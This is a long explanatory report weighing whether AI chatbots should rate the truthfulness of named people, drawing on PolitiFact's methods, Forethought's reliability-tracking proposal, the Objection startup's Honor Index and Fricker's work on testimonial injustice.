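# Should AI systems rate the truthfulness of named individuals?

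## What it means to rate a person's truthfulness

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok about public figures every day, and sometimes they ask whether to believe a politician, a journalist or a television pundit. The chatbot can reply with a verdict, a number, a summary of what the person has said over the years, or a refusal, and people disagree about which it should give. Fact-checkers, the journalists who research public statements and publish whether they are accurate, faced much the same problem well before chatbots arrived. Most of the evidence comes from their work, and so concerns public figures in the United States.

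Suppose a chatbot receives three requests: "Is this claim by the senator true?", "Is the senator honest?" and "Rank these five politicians by truthfulness." Each calls for a different kind of judgement.

Asking whether a claim is true means asking about a particular sentence said on a particular date. A document or a set of statistics usually bears on it, and a reader who dislikes the answer can check the same source. Occasionally someone first has to establish whether the speaker said it at all. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sorted questions that users of the social network X had put to its chatbot, Grok. About 90% of the answered questions disputed a stated fact, and under 5% concerned whether a quotation was genuine.

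The question "Is the senator honest?" covers thousands of statements, nearly all of them unchecked, and on most readings the answer also depends on what the senator was thinking at the time. Ranking five politicians by honesty also requires a common standard, but their records may be hard to compare. One may talk in statistics and another in slogans, which leave little to check. One may have thirty years on the record and another eighteen months. A ranking still puts all five in order, even where the evidence doesn't show which of two politicians is more honest.

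In this report, a *claim rating* is a verdict on whether one statement is true or false. A *person rating* is a score, rank or overall verdict on how truthful or reliable a named individual is. A *scorecard* is a tally of the claim ratings that one fact-checker has given to one person's statements. A *track record* is the documented history of a person's checkable statements, predictions and promises, including the many that no fact-checker has checked. A scorecard becomes a person rating when someone treats the tally as a measure of the person, which is easy to do without noticing.

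### Four things the number could measure

A rating of a person's truthfulness might measure how often their statements are false. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many statements they have made, and nobody has a complete list of what any politician has said. This is still the easiest of the possible measures to work with, because it is built from ratings of individual claims, which people can check.

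A rating might instead measure lying, which depends on what the speaker believed. Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional one, which has four conditions: someone makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. This definition does not require the statement to be false.

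The encyclopedia's examples show that whether a statement is false does not determine whether it is a lie. George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He is wrong, but he believes what he is saying, so he has not lied. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there, so on the traditional definition he lied while saying something true. In a third example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call this a palter, an attempt to deceive by saying something true, and the traditional definition does not count it as a lie.

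Some writers say a lie must also be false. Under that definition, Sartre's prisoner did not lie, but a fact-checker would still have to show what George believed.

Journalists have faced the same problem. In *Why PolitiFact doesn’t use the word ‘lie’*, Holan (2018), then editor of the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, explained that a checker can establish that a statement is wrong, but some speakers sincerely believe what they say, and it is hard to tell from outside which ones do. When asked whether Donald Trump lies a lot, Holan preferred to answer that he has "a documented problem with speaking accurately". PolitiFact still avoided the word "lie" in June 2026, when Jacobson (2026) restated the policy in *What we learned from investigating presidential falsehoods*.

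PolitiFact avoids the word "lie" except in its annual Lie of the Year. Sanders (2025), in *What to make of an abysmal year for truth?*, gave the criteria: people repeat the claim often, it is demonstrably false, and it has consequences. None of these concerns what the speaker believed, so the award is hard to reconcile with PolitiFact's reason for avoiding the word the rest of the year.

Repeating a debunked claim is some evidence that the speaker knows it is false. Glenn Kessler, who ran the Washington Post's Fact Checker column, gave false claims up to four "Pinocchios". According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, he might give a worse mark to a politician who kept using a debunked statistic, since that politician was by then on notice. This is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because the politician may never have read the correction, or may have read it and thought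 the fact-checker wrong. Proving a lie usually takes other evidence, such as a private message that contradicts the public statement, and for most false statements none turns up.

No one can check a prediction against the facts when it is made, and a forecast of a 70% chance is consistent with either outcome, so judging a forecaster means waiting for the results of many forecasts. It also means being careful about what the person actually predicted. In September 2009 Barack Obama said that the Chicago White Sox could "mathematically" still reach the playoffs, and PolitiFact rated this True. The White Sox then missed the playoffs, but the rating was still right because he had made a claim about arithmetic, not a prediction. A pundit who is sincere and careful with facts can still be a terrible forecaster. It would be odd to call such a person untruthful, though "unreliable" might be fair.

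Lastly, a rating might measure whether the person kept promises. PolitiFact tracks promises on separate meters and, according to *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, rates them by outcome, regardless of intentions or effort. A president who fights for a bill and loses in Congress can get a Promise Broken. A promise can also move from Kept to Broken years later if the official reverses course. The share of promises kept therefore reflects political power, luck and the size of the promises as well as good faith, and a cautious politician who promises little will do well.

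One statement can fall into all of these categories. Obama assured Americans that they could keep their health plan if they liked it, a statement PolitiFact named its Lie of the Year for 2013. His assurance was a claim about the contents of a law, a forecast of what insurers would do, and a promise from the person best placed to keep it. Anyone who wants a single number for truthfulness has to decide how to weigh a false statistic against a failed forecast and a broken promise, and there is no agreed way to do that.

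### How PolitiFact checks a claim

PolitiFact began in 2007 as a project of a Florida newspaper, now called the Tampa Bay Times, and the nonprofit Poynter Institute owns it today. Its procedure is a good model of professional claim rating because PolitiFact has published the steps.

Staff choose statements that are checkable and newsworthy, so the sample is not random. A reporter asks the speaker for evidence, then looks at earlier fact-checks, searches databases, consults experts, and tries to find original documents. Sources speak on the record, and the finished article lists them. The burden of proof is on the speaker. Under *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), the ruling also depends on the information available when the person spoke, so later events do not turn a reasonable statement into a false one.

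A PolitiFact reporter recommends a rating, and the article goes to a panel of at least three editors. They ask whether the statement is literally true, whether it has another reasonable reading, whether the speaker supplied proof, and how PolitiFact has ruled on similar statements. Two votes out of three decide the rating. According to Ballotpedia, Lucas Graves, a researcher who sat in on 25 of these meetings, found that they often lasted 10 to 15 minutes and usually ended in a unanimous vote, though a few took hours. Once, PolitiFact had to replace a panelist who could not decide.

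The verdict is one of six steps on a scale that PolitiFact calls the Truth-O-Meter:

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing important missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but short of important details or out of context |
| Mostly False | Some truth in it, but it ignores facts that would change the impression |
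| False | Inaccurate |
| Pants on Fire | Inaccurate and ridiculous |

In the site's first weeks, Adair (2007) explained in *Behind the Meter* that the Truth-O-Meter has middle steps because a statement can fall short of the truth without being false. These steps therefore measure something other than falsehood. An answer like Mary's, accurate in every word, would lose marks for what it leaves out, while George's honest mistake would be rated False. The scale penalises some deceptions that are not lies, and it cannot distinguish an honest error from a lie.

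Other fact-checkers do not use a scale. Brooks Jackson, who co-founded FactCheck.org, objected that there is no agreed method for determining how untrue a partly true statement is. He cited a senator who said that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll behind the claim, 40% called themselves conservative, which was more than the share who chose moderate (35%) or liberal (21%) but not a majority. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True and later Half True. Jackson said FactCheck.org would have called it false on the same evidence and then explained what the senator could correctly have said.

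### From rulings to report cards

An organisation that has given one politician thirty rulings on a fixed scale can easily count them. PolitiFact already published such tallies, which it called report cards, and in March 2012 it launched pages that showed several side by side. *New feature compares PolitiFact report cards* (Adair, 2012) announced pages for that year's presidential candidates and for the Republican and Democratic parties, with congressional leaders and campaign groups to follow. Readers could click on any rating to see the statements behind it. Adair hoped to add percentages to make comparison easier.

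These were scorecards in the strict sense, and whether such a tally reflects the politician or the editors' choice of statements is a separate problem. But tallies were soon used to judge character. Looking back on its 2015 Lie of the Year, PolitiFact noted that by that December it had rated 76% of Trump's claims Mostly False or worse, and it used the figure to help describe him as a candidate with an unprecedented disregard for the truth. That description may well have been fair, but it rates the person on the basis of a scorecard.

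### What changes when an AI system answers

The obvious difference is scale. Wack and Warren cite a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, on X between February and September 2025. Grok typically replies within seconds. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) puts the number of X users asking Grok for a fact-check at tens of thousands a day by March 2026. These figures cover requests about posts. They don't show how often people ask a chatbot to judge a person, which mostly happens in private conversations that outsiders cannot count.

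A chatbot may also rate a wider range of people than PolitiFact, which checks officials, candidates, activists, pundits and others who speak up in public life. It will accept any name a user types and, unless its developer has trained it to decline, may judge the truthfulness of a schoolteacher, a landlord or a former spouse. A private person has no collection of transcripts or earlier fact-checks to draw on. The system may find one angry review, a lawsuit that was later dropped, or the record of a different person with the same name. We can learn very little from the evidence on politicians about how such ratings would turn out.

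Fact-checkers and chatbots also differ in who is responsible for the answer. PolitiFact prints the names of the writer and editor beside each ruling, and Adair invited readers to write to them. The panel reconsiders a ruling if it contains a serious mistake. A chatbot's answer has a company behind it but no author, and often no visible evidence. In the sample that Wack and Warren studied, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source. Another 59.8% referred to reports or searches without identifying them, and the rest gave only a verdict. Corrections are haphazard. Mantzarlis mentions, for example, that X's head of product publicly corrected Grok.

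An AI model's verdict can also change when the same prompt is repeated. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave AI models 84 false health claims and ran each prompt three times. Depending on the prompt and the evidence supplied, GPT-5 returned the same verdict in all three runs for 71% to 95% of the claims, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 86% to 100%. In an earlier experiment, described in Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, researchers put more than 700 scientific hypotheses to ChatGPT ten times each and found it consistent on only 73% of them.

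Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In the setting where Claude Opus 4.7 never changed its verdict, it labelled only 45% of the false claims as incorrect. Verdicts also depended on the prompt. When GPT-5 had the full text of the cited study, replacing a short prompt with a detailed one raised the share of verdicts calling the claims incorrect from 33% to 75%. These results concern health claims that cite a scientific paper, and the percentages may not apply to politics. But a chatbot that generates a new rating of a person for each user could give two voters different scores for the same senator on the same day, and neither voter would have any way to know.

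A developer could remove some of these differences, for instance by publishing one fixed score per politician, with sources and a way to submit complaints. The result would be close to a PolitiFact report card researched by a machine, and it would not settle whether anyone should publish such a score.

There are three main positions on whether an AI system should rate a named person's truthfulness. The first is that it should score the person, because users want to know whom to trust and a record of past statements is relevant evidence. The second is that it should judge only single statements and give no verdict on the speaker. The third is that it should describe the person's track record, including false claims, corrections, and promises kept and broken, without turning it into a score.

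## The case for scoring people on their record

People learn most of what they believe about public affairs from others and have no time to check it. A viewer who watches an hour of political television may hear dozens of factual claims and look up none of them. The viewer still has to decide how far to trust each speaker, and usually goes by party, manner, fame, or a vague memory of who was right last time. Supporters of person ratings argue that everybody already rates speakers, mostly on poor evidence, and that a score calculated from what a speaker has said should be more reliable than a hunch.

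A speaker's record is evidence about claims that nobody has checked yet. Suppose Ann, an economist, has been right in 95% of her statements about trade, and Ben, another economist, in 60% of his. Each makes a new claim about trade, and for each claim a listener finds one piece of supporting evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives Ann about a 97% chance of being right and Ben a 75% chance. A listener who treated the two claims alike would be ignoring useful information. The calculation assumes that the new claims resemble the old ones, so Ann's record on trade is only weak evidence about whether her views on vaccines are right.

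Supporters also argue that scoring people would discourage false statements, and Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) makes this argument most fully. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, describes a public sphere in which being wrong has almost no consequences. Pundits whose bold predictions fail make new ones, politicians promise the impossible and count on voters to forget, and company heads exaggerate what their AI can do, knowing that the hype will fade before anyone holds them to it. If readers could easily see a speaker's record, a false statement would count against the speaker later even if it won attention on the day.

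Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from this change in behaviour rather than from readers avoiding particular falsehoods. It compares honesty to corruption. When lying is rare, people disapprove of it and think a suspected lie is worth investigating, so they do better by being honest. Once lying is common, nobody bothers to investigate or object, and liars do better. Making claims easier to check might move a society from the bad state to the good one.

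This argument is respectable, but it doesn't include any measurement of how much speakers would change. It also depends on the right people seeing the ratings and caring about them. A politician loses nothing if the voters who matter have never heard of the rating or think the rater is on the other side. Forethought concedes that most people wouldn't seek out such a tool, and suggests building it into platforms they already use or aiming it at experts whom others follow.

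### How reliability tracking would work

Forethought proposes "reliability tracking", a browser tool that rates public figures on their past statements and attaches warnings to those who are unreliable. An imaginary technology executive can illustrate the steps.

The system first compiles a database of the executive's public statements. It then samples specific claims from the database, records when the executive made each one, and classifies each as a factual claim, a prediction or a promise. An AI model scores the claims by comparing factual claims with primary sources, comparing predictions with what happened next, and checking whether the executive kept each promise in good time. The system then combines the scores into a separate rating for each type of claim. Users can open a rating, look at the evaluations behind it and adjust the method. Forethought would also like the tool to spot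 patterns, such as when a person is reliable on one topic but keeps overpromising on another.

Keeping the types separate matters because a pooled score depends on how many statements of each type a person makes. Suppose the sample holds 350 factual claims, of which 92% are accurate, 150 predictions, of which 40% came true, and 100 promises, of which the executive kept 55%. The pooled score is 73%. If the executive then states another 350 routine facts with the same accuracy, the pooled score rises to 80%, though the executive has not improved at any of the three. Separate ratings would not change. They also avoid the problem of weighing one type against another, at least until a user asks which of two people is more reliable overall.

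A sample from a large database should also be less skewed than PolitiFact's selection of newsworthy statements, though it can be no better than the database.

Forethought thinks this is more or less feasible with current technology and says early prototypes exist. Evaluating one claim might take a few thousand tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies price text, and a meaningful record might need hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on the depth and quality of the analysis. At $300 each, covering all 535 members of the US Congress would cost about $160,000. That is a small expense for a newspaper or an AI company that can show the results to millions of readers, though a large one for a single voter.

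The AI would make mistakes, but Forethought thinks developers could very likely make these small enough for the ratings to carry a meaningful signal. Simple arithmetic gives this some support. If a checker misses 30% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, a speaker who is wrong 10% of the time would appear to be wrong 11.5% of the time, and one who is wrong 40% of the time would appear to be wrong 31% of the time. The gap between the two speakers shrinks, but the less accurate one still gets the worse rating. So a checker that is too unreliable to trust on a single claim can still be good enough for rating people.

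That only works if the checker makes the same kinds of mistake about everyone. If it is harsher on one party, or on people who speak in slang, averaging over a thousand claims will preserve that bias and make the resulting score look precise. Forethought proposes "flip tests" to evaluate AI systems in general for such biases, but does not list them as part of the tracker.

### Forethought's answers to the obvious difficulties

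Many political statements are too vague to be rated true or false. Forethought's best guess is to score each plausible reading separately and take a weighted average. Suppose a mayor says that crime is down, and 60% of listeners would take this to mean violent crime, which has fallen, while 40% would take it to mean all crime, which has risen. The mayor would score 0.6. This method is sensible, but somebody has to choose the weights, and a small change in them moves the score. The method also gives partial credit to speakers who are vague on purpose.

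People disagree about which sources to trust on controversial subjects. Forethought suggests letting users choose the sources, or marking the claim as controversial. Marking seems safer, because with user-chosen sources two readers could see very different scores for the same senator. Each score would measure how well the senator agrees with the outlets that the reader's own side prefers, which could make partisans more confident without telling them anything new.

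Speakers would also try to game the system, perhaps by deleting posts that turned out wrong or by sticking to dull statements that nobody could fault. To counter this, Forethought would also track who deletes posts and who says anything interesting, and it imagines leaderboards that score technology pundits on both trustworthiness and novelty. People with poor ratings would have reason to attack the tool, and perhaps to launch rival tools that flatter them. Forethought thinks a method that outsiders can audit is probably essential for trust.

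To address the risk of lawsuits, Forethought recommends using a highly transparent method and stating clearly that the tool only reports what the method produces. Transparency would let a wrongly rated person find the error, but the published statement about them would still be false.

Forethought suggests that a developer first automate the assessment of individual statements and keep improving it until engaged readers find it highly reliable. The developer would start rating people only after that.

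### Scoring pundits' predictions

Pundits are an attractive first target because events eventually show whether many of their predictions were right, so no editor has to decide. Forethought lists technology pundits as a possible niche. It also suggests assessing companies' statements for investors who trade on them, and building an internal tool that would let an organisation's staff see whose forecasts have held up.

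Its basic test, whether a prediction agrees with what happened, is too crude for forecasts that come with a probability. Statisticians grade these with scoring rules such as the Brier score, which takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. If two pundits each make ten predictions and get seven right, one who said "70%" every time scores 0.21, while one who expressed total certainty every time scores 0.30. The certain pundit was right most of the time but still did worse than someone who said "50%" to everything, who would have scored 0.25.

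An automated system could do this arithmetic instantly, but turning what pundits say on television into numbers is difficult. When a pundit says that a candidate "could be in real trouble", the AI has to decide what probability that expresses, what would count as trouble, and by when. If it reads the phrase as 80% for one pundit and 55% for another, their scores will differ for reasons unrelated to foresight. Pundits also choose which questions to answer. One who forecasts only safe incumbents will look much more accurate than one who forecasts close races, so a fair comparison requires both to have answered the same questions, which they seldom have.

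### How much one blatant falsehood should count

Forethought's proposal has a precursor in work on how truthful AI systems themselves should be. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI and two Oxford institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, proposed holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard doesn't depend on what the system believed.

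The researchers thought AI systems should face stricter standards than people do, because AI systems would be cheaper to monitor and their freedom to say false things seemed less worth protecting. Their argument therefore doesn't automatically justify using the method on human speakers. They also worried that political interests might capture whatever body judged truthfulness and use it for censorship or propaganda. That danger is at least as serious when the body is judging politicians.

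A draft scoring method, left out of the finished paper, addresses a problem any tracker will meet. Suppose one speaker makes a single statement that is definitely false, and another makes four statements that are each 75% true. Adding up the falsity of their statements treats the speakers as equal, because four times 0.25 is 1. The draft's premise was that the definite falsehood is much worse, so the method raised each statement's degree of falsity to the fourth power, an exponent offered only as a best guess. The definite falsehood still counts as 1, while the four doubtful statements now add up to about 0.016.

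Most people would probably agree with the direction of that adjustment, but its size is harder to settle. Under the fourth power, the mayor's statement that crime is down, which was 0.4 false, would incur a penalty of less than 0.03. Forty such statements would add up to about the same penalty as one plain error in a statistic. A politician with good advisers would soon learn to avoid definite statements. With no exponent, a careful speaker who makes many slightly imprecise statements would receive as large a penalty as an occasional brazen liar. The right exponent can't be determined from the record of a person's statements, and changing the exponent can change who scores better.

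### Objection and the Honor Index

In April 2026 a company called Objection began selling something close to a rating of individual journalists. It has a panel of AI models rule on disputed claims in the media, and it plans to give each reporter a score called the Honor Index. Its founder, Aron D'Souza, is a lawyer who led the lawsuit that bankrupted the news site Gawker in 2016. The investor Peter Thiel, who secretly financed that lawsuit, also backs Objection, according to Popular Information's *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI*.

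A case begins when someone picks a specific statement in a published article and pays to challenge it. The minimum fee is $2,000, according to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*. Any member of the public may file, which Salon (2026) contrasted with defamation suits, where the person suing must have standing. According to Objection's *Objector FAQ*, the author may then offer to retract, correct or apologise, and the objector decides whether to accept. If they don't reach an agreement, investigators collect evidence, a countdown runs, and the AI panel returns a verdict of true, false or insufficient evidence. In its launch announcement, Objection said investigators could earn up to $10,000 for a case, a case typically lasted about three days, and the whole record would go into a public data room.

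The panel combines models from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Some argue each side, others look for flaws, and a neutral group decides. The company claims that using different models cancels out their blind spots. This would be true if their mistakes were unrelated. Five models that were each right 80% of the time would then produce a correct majority about 94% of the time. But models that learned from much of the same text are likely to share some mistakes, and voting can't correct a mistake that all five make. D'Souza has also said that leading models apply the law consistently "100% of the time". That is hard to believe, because in the health-claim tests described earlier they sometimes changed their verdict when researchers repeated the same prompt.

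Objection's *Honor Index*, which runs from 0 to 1000, tracks accuracy, quality of sourcing, long-term consistency and good-faith participation in the company's process. A favourable judgment raises the score and an unfavourable one lowers it. Under the rules in Objection's *How It Works*, an author may stay silent, but silence "carries reputational consequences". In a sample scorecard, Popular Information found that reporters lost points for not taking part in investigations of their work.

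Michael Sackler, a film financier and an heir to the drug company Purdue Pharma, paid Objection to assess a sceptical profile that Gary Baum of The Hollywood Reporter had written five years before. An email on 21 April told Baum that the outcome would affect his Honor Index score, "a measure of the veracity of your published work". beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial* reproduces the opening of Baum's account, in which he says he replied that his publication stood by the article. The email described the score incorrectly. Under the company's own rules, a reporter with a flawless article can lose points by ignoring a stranger's email, so the score measures something besides veracity.

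D'Souza's defence of the company starts from the claim that the press passes judgement on people who have no efficient way to make it prove what it says, according to the launch release quoted in City AM's *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel*. Suing takes years and costs more than most people have. D'Souza says that even the wrestler Hulk Hogan, who sued Gawker, couldn't have afforded his case alone. He told Spear's *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire* that the wealthy people he knows mostly want an independent report saying that the story was untrue, rather than damages. The argument has some merit, because a person wrongly accused in an article has few affordable remedies, and a published file of evidence that anyone can examine would be a useful one.

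Critics have concentrated on anonymous sources. Novara Media's *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists* (2026) reported that Objection puts claims from anonymous whistleblowers near the bottom of its ranking of evidence. Objection's *Evidence & Standards* favours official records, peer-reviewed research and verifiable data, and excludes anything unsourced. Employees who expose wrongdoing often talk only if the reporter conceals their names. D'Souza told the technology news site TechCrunch that journalists could upload identifying information about such sources to Objection's AI, which would certify them. But a reporter who has promised confidentiality would break that promise by giving the name to a company whose customers include the people under investigation. According to Salon, D'Souza has gone further and argued that information shouldn't count if its source can't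 be named.

Readers have reason to be wary of anonymous claims, which are sometimes wrong or self-serving. When a rater can't verify a claim, the fair verdict is "insufficient evidence", which is one of Objection's options. But the Honor Index also counts quality of sourcing, so a reporter who investigates powerful institutions through confidential sources could score lower than one who rewrites official announcements.

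The fee has drawn just as much criticism. Objection presents it as a safeguard against frivolous complaints, alongside a ban on anonymous participation, limits on coordinated campaigns, and appeals, but the fee also filters out poor complainants. *The website putting journalists on trial* (Roush, 2026) quotes the interview with Baum, in which D'Souza described the ideal customer as someone with "low distribution but high wealth" and gave Sackler as the example. He argued that many journalists are more powerful than billionaires. Some very rich people may have no way of reaching an audience, but a schoolteacher defamed by a local paper has no audience either, and probably can't spare $2,000.

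Objection produced little evidence of whether its ratings worked. About two weeks after the launch, Popular Information reported that the company had not publicly graded any real journalist and that its own employees had started every case it had publicly investigated. Those cases had led to rulings that sexual abuse took place at a Christian summer camp in Missouri and that the podcaster Joe Rogan did not recommend livestock dewormer for COVID-19. One model had also returned a finding, with 89% confidence, that Brigitte Macron is not a man.

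In late May 2026, the company took its site down. By the end of June, the homepage carried only a notice that Objection was rebuilding in response to feedback. D'Souza gave Parmar (2026) a different reason in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*. He said the team was retooling because customers had asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them.

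### Which criticisms apply to any person rating

Much of what is wrong with the Honor Index comes from choices that another designer could reverse. A rating system doesn't have to charge the aggrieved party a fee. Forethought's tracker would sample statements from the whole public record, so a reporter with 500 sound articles would not be judged only on three that rich opponents challenged. A rating system also doesn't have to count cooperation toward the score. Forethought warns against general reputation scores that mix many dimensions, as the Honor Index does, because they are easier to game. Forethought would also let users change the formula. Objection says that all its decisions can be appealed, but an appeal contests one verdict and does not change the formula.

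Only part of the problem with anonymous sourcing is specific to Objection. A better system could avoid penalising claims it can't verify, but it would then have to leave them out of the score. For some investigative reporters, those claims are their most important work, so their scores would be based on their more routine claims. The same goes for intelligence officials and company insiders, whose most consequential statements may concern things that no public document records.

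Other difficulties would remain no matter who owned the system. Somebody has to set the penalty for a vague claim and the exponent for a blatant one. Even if users can adjust these settings, most will see the defaults, so whoever chooses the defaults in effect chooses the ranking. The underlying verdicts also have to be about equally accurate for every speaker, or the comparison is unfair however many claims it covers. Even a representative sample of a person's past statements may not resemble the one a listener is wondering about now. A published score that is wrong can injure someone and expose the publisher to a defamation suit, whether the publisher is a startup with a grievance against the press or a developer with none.

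## The case for judging statements and never people

An AI system could check any claim a user brings to it and show the evidence, but decline to score, rank or judge the person who made it. If a user asked whether a senator is honest, the system would instead offer to check anything the senator has said. This refusal is narrower than avoiding politics altogether.

### Evidence about the claim

A liar who says the bank closes at five is right if it does. Someone who judges claims by their source will reject true statements from people they dislike and accept false ones from people they admire.

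The arithmetic behind person ratings also shows that a speaker's record matters little once there is strong evidence about the claim itself. Ann and Ben, the economists in the earlier example, had been right about trade 95% and 60% of the time. Suppose each makes a new claim, and a listener finds official figures supporting it that are 200 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann's chance of being right rises to 99.97% and Ben's to 99.7%. An AI system that can search government statistics in seconds will often have evidence this strong. Adding a warning about Ben would give the user almost no information and might lead them to doubt a well-supported claim.

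The argument is much weaker when there is no other evidence to search. A senator may describe a threat that the president made in a private meeting, or a defector may describe a prison that no inspector has seen. In such cases, a claim still has a 95% chance of being true if it comes from Ann and a 60% chance if it comes from Ben. A system that answers "I can't verify this" to both is accurate, but it leaves out the speaker's reliability, which is the only thing that distinguishes the two claims.

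When two witnesses contradict each other and nobody else was in the room, a jury has to decide whom to believe. American federal rules of evidence let a lawyer attack a witness's character for truthfulness, and they generally admit recent convictions for crimes of dishonesty such as perjury. Editors also consider whether a source has misled them before. But a jury uses the witness's past for one decision and doesn't issue a lasting score. The same federal rules generally forbid using someone's character to prove what they did on a particular day. Courts treat a person's record as useful but easy to overuse, which seems about right and is less strict than never considering the person.

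The rule is also harder to state than it looks. The system would have to answer "Was the senator convicted of perjury in 2011?" but decline "Is it true that the senator is a habitual liar?", although both are phrased as requests to check a claim. A user could also submit fifty of the senator's statements and count the verdicts, which would produce a scorecard even if the system does not compile one.

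### Testimonial injustice

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) argued that disbelieving someone can wrong them. Hearers give every speaker some degree of credibility. When it is less than the evidence warrants, Fricker calls the shortfall a credibility deficit, and when the hearer's prejudice causes the deficit, she calls it a *testimonial injustice*. Her central case is prejudice about social identity, such as race or sex, which also harms people at work, in court and in politics. The victim is wronged "in her capacity as a knower" because others won't accept the knowledge she has to give.

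Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors are so prejudiced that they sincerely believe he is guilty. The example suits the case for judging statements because the jurors had decisive evidence, and their opinion of the speaker kept them from using it.

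An AI model could learn similar prejudices from the text it trains on. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) apply Fricker's term to AI fact-checkers that doubt a claim because of who posted it, and they warn against using their results to rank people's credibility. A biased rating of a person could do more damage than a biased verdict on one statement, since readers would apply the rating to everything the person said afterwards.

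Fricker's text, though, doesn't support a ban on rating people. She says that hearers must match a speaker's credibility to "the evidence that he is offering the truth". Three hundred documented falsehoods are evidence of that kind, so trusting a politician less because of them is not an injustice in her sense. She also thinks that hearers need stereotypes as a shortcut for judging a speaker on the spot, and that some of those stereotypes are prejudiced. If so, withholding a good record can hurt the people she worries about. A nurse whom patients doubt because of her accent would be better off if they could see that she is nearly always right.

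Fricker doesn't count honest mistakes as testimonial injustice either. She imagines an ethicist who looks a man up online, mistakes him for a medical doctor, and gives too little weight to his views on moral philosophy. The man is actually an ethicist employed in a medical department. Fricker calls this an innocent error and says that even a "hopelessly careless web search" would not make it a testimonial injustice. Some later philosophers hold that testimonial injustice doesn't require prejudice. An AI system that confuses two people with the same name makes much the same mistake, and the person it misjudges can lose a job whether or not the mistake counts as testimonial injustice. On Fricker's account, an objection to a rating that is wrong but not prejudiced needs a different basis.

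### Concentrated influence

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and around 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). A handful of companies make most of these chatbots, so if one company's model gave a journalist a low rating for truthfulness, that rating could reach more people than any newspaper does.

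Suppose a hundred newspapers each have a 10% chance of wrongly calling a reporter dishonest, and their mistakes are unrelated. About ten will get it wrong, and a reader who looks around will find about ninety that don't. If everyone instead asks one chatbot with the same 10% error rate, there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that everybody is. The average number of misled readers is the same in both cases, but when the chatbot is wrong, the reporter has no competing account to point to.

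Fricker's discussion of social power helps explain when a person's rating matters. A teacher who grades students has power over them because employers look at grades. A truthfulness score on a page nobody reads is harmless, but it becomes powerful once television producers use it to choose guests or a search engine uses it to order results. Power can also affect people without anyone exercising it. Fricker's example is a traffic warden, whose ability to issue fines affects drivers who never receive one. A pundit who fears a lower score might stop exaggerating, or might drop a true claim that is hard to verify. Forethought is counting on this kind of pressure to make public figures more honest, while opponents of rating people worry about it. Which side is right depends largely on how well the score measures honesty.

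An AI system can draw accusations of political bias by naming only a few people. In March 2026, OECD's *Google Gemini AI Accused of Political Bias in Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) recorded a complaint that Google's Gemini chatbot had listed several Republican senators, but no Democrats, as violating hate speech policies. The entry is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of what Gemini did, and the complaint wasn't about truthfulness. But scoring senators for honesty would invite the same complaint about every one of them.

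Judging only statements reduces this influence but doesn't remove it. When a company's chatbot tells millions of people that a claim about vaccines is false, it also affects the reputation of everyone who made the claim. Readers can at least compare that verdict with the sources. To check a rating of a person, they would have to go through hundreds of verdicts and the formula that combined them, which hardly anyone will do.

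### Private individuals

A person's accuracy score is unreliable when few of their statements can be checked. A senator has decades of transcripts, but a schoolteacher may have only three checkable statements in a local paper. If one is false, a system that scores people would rate the teacher 67% accurate. Among people who are right 95% of the time, about one in seven would get at least one of three statements wrong and receive that score or worse.

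A teacher is less able than a politician to answer a bad truthfulness rating. If a head of department asks a chatbot about a teacher who has applied for a job, reads the answer, and doesn't call, the teacher might never find out about the rating. Even a teacher who did would have no audience for a rebuttal and probably no money for a lawyer. A politician can respond at the next press conference, and may even use the rating to raise money.

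People often have more at stake in trusting a private individual than a senator. Someone may be about to pay a builder a large deposit, or send savings to a person they met online, and refusing to discuss the builder could protect a swindler. A system that judges only statements can still help a good deal without assessing the builder's character. It can check whether the builder's licence number is real and whether the company exists, and it can say that a request for payment in gift cards is a common sign of fraud.

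This is a strong argument against rating private people, but it doesn't apply to senators. A developer who accepted it would still have to decide who counts as private, and a teacher whose speech at a school board meeting has just spread across the internet would be a borderline case.

### Habitual deceivers

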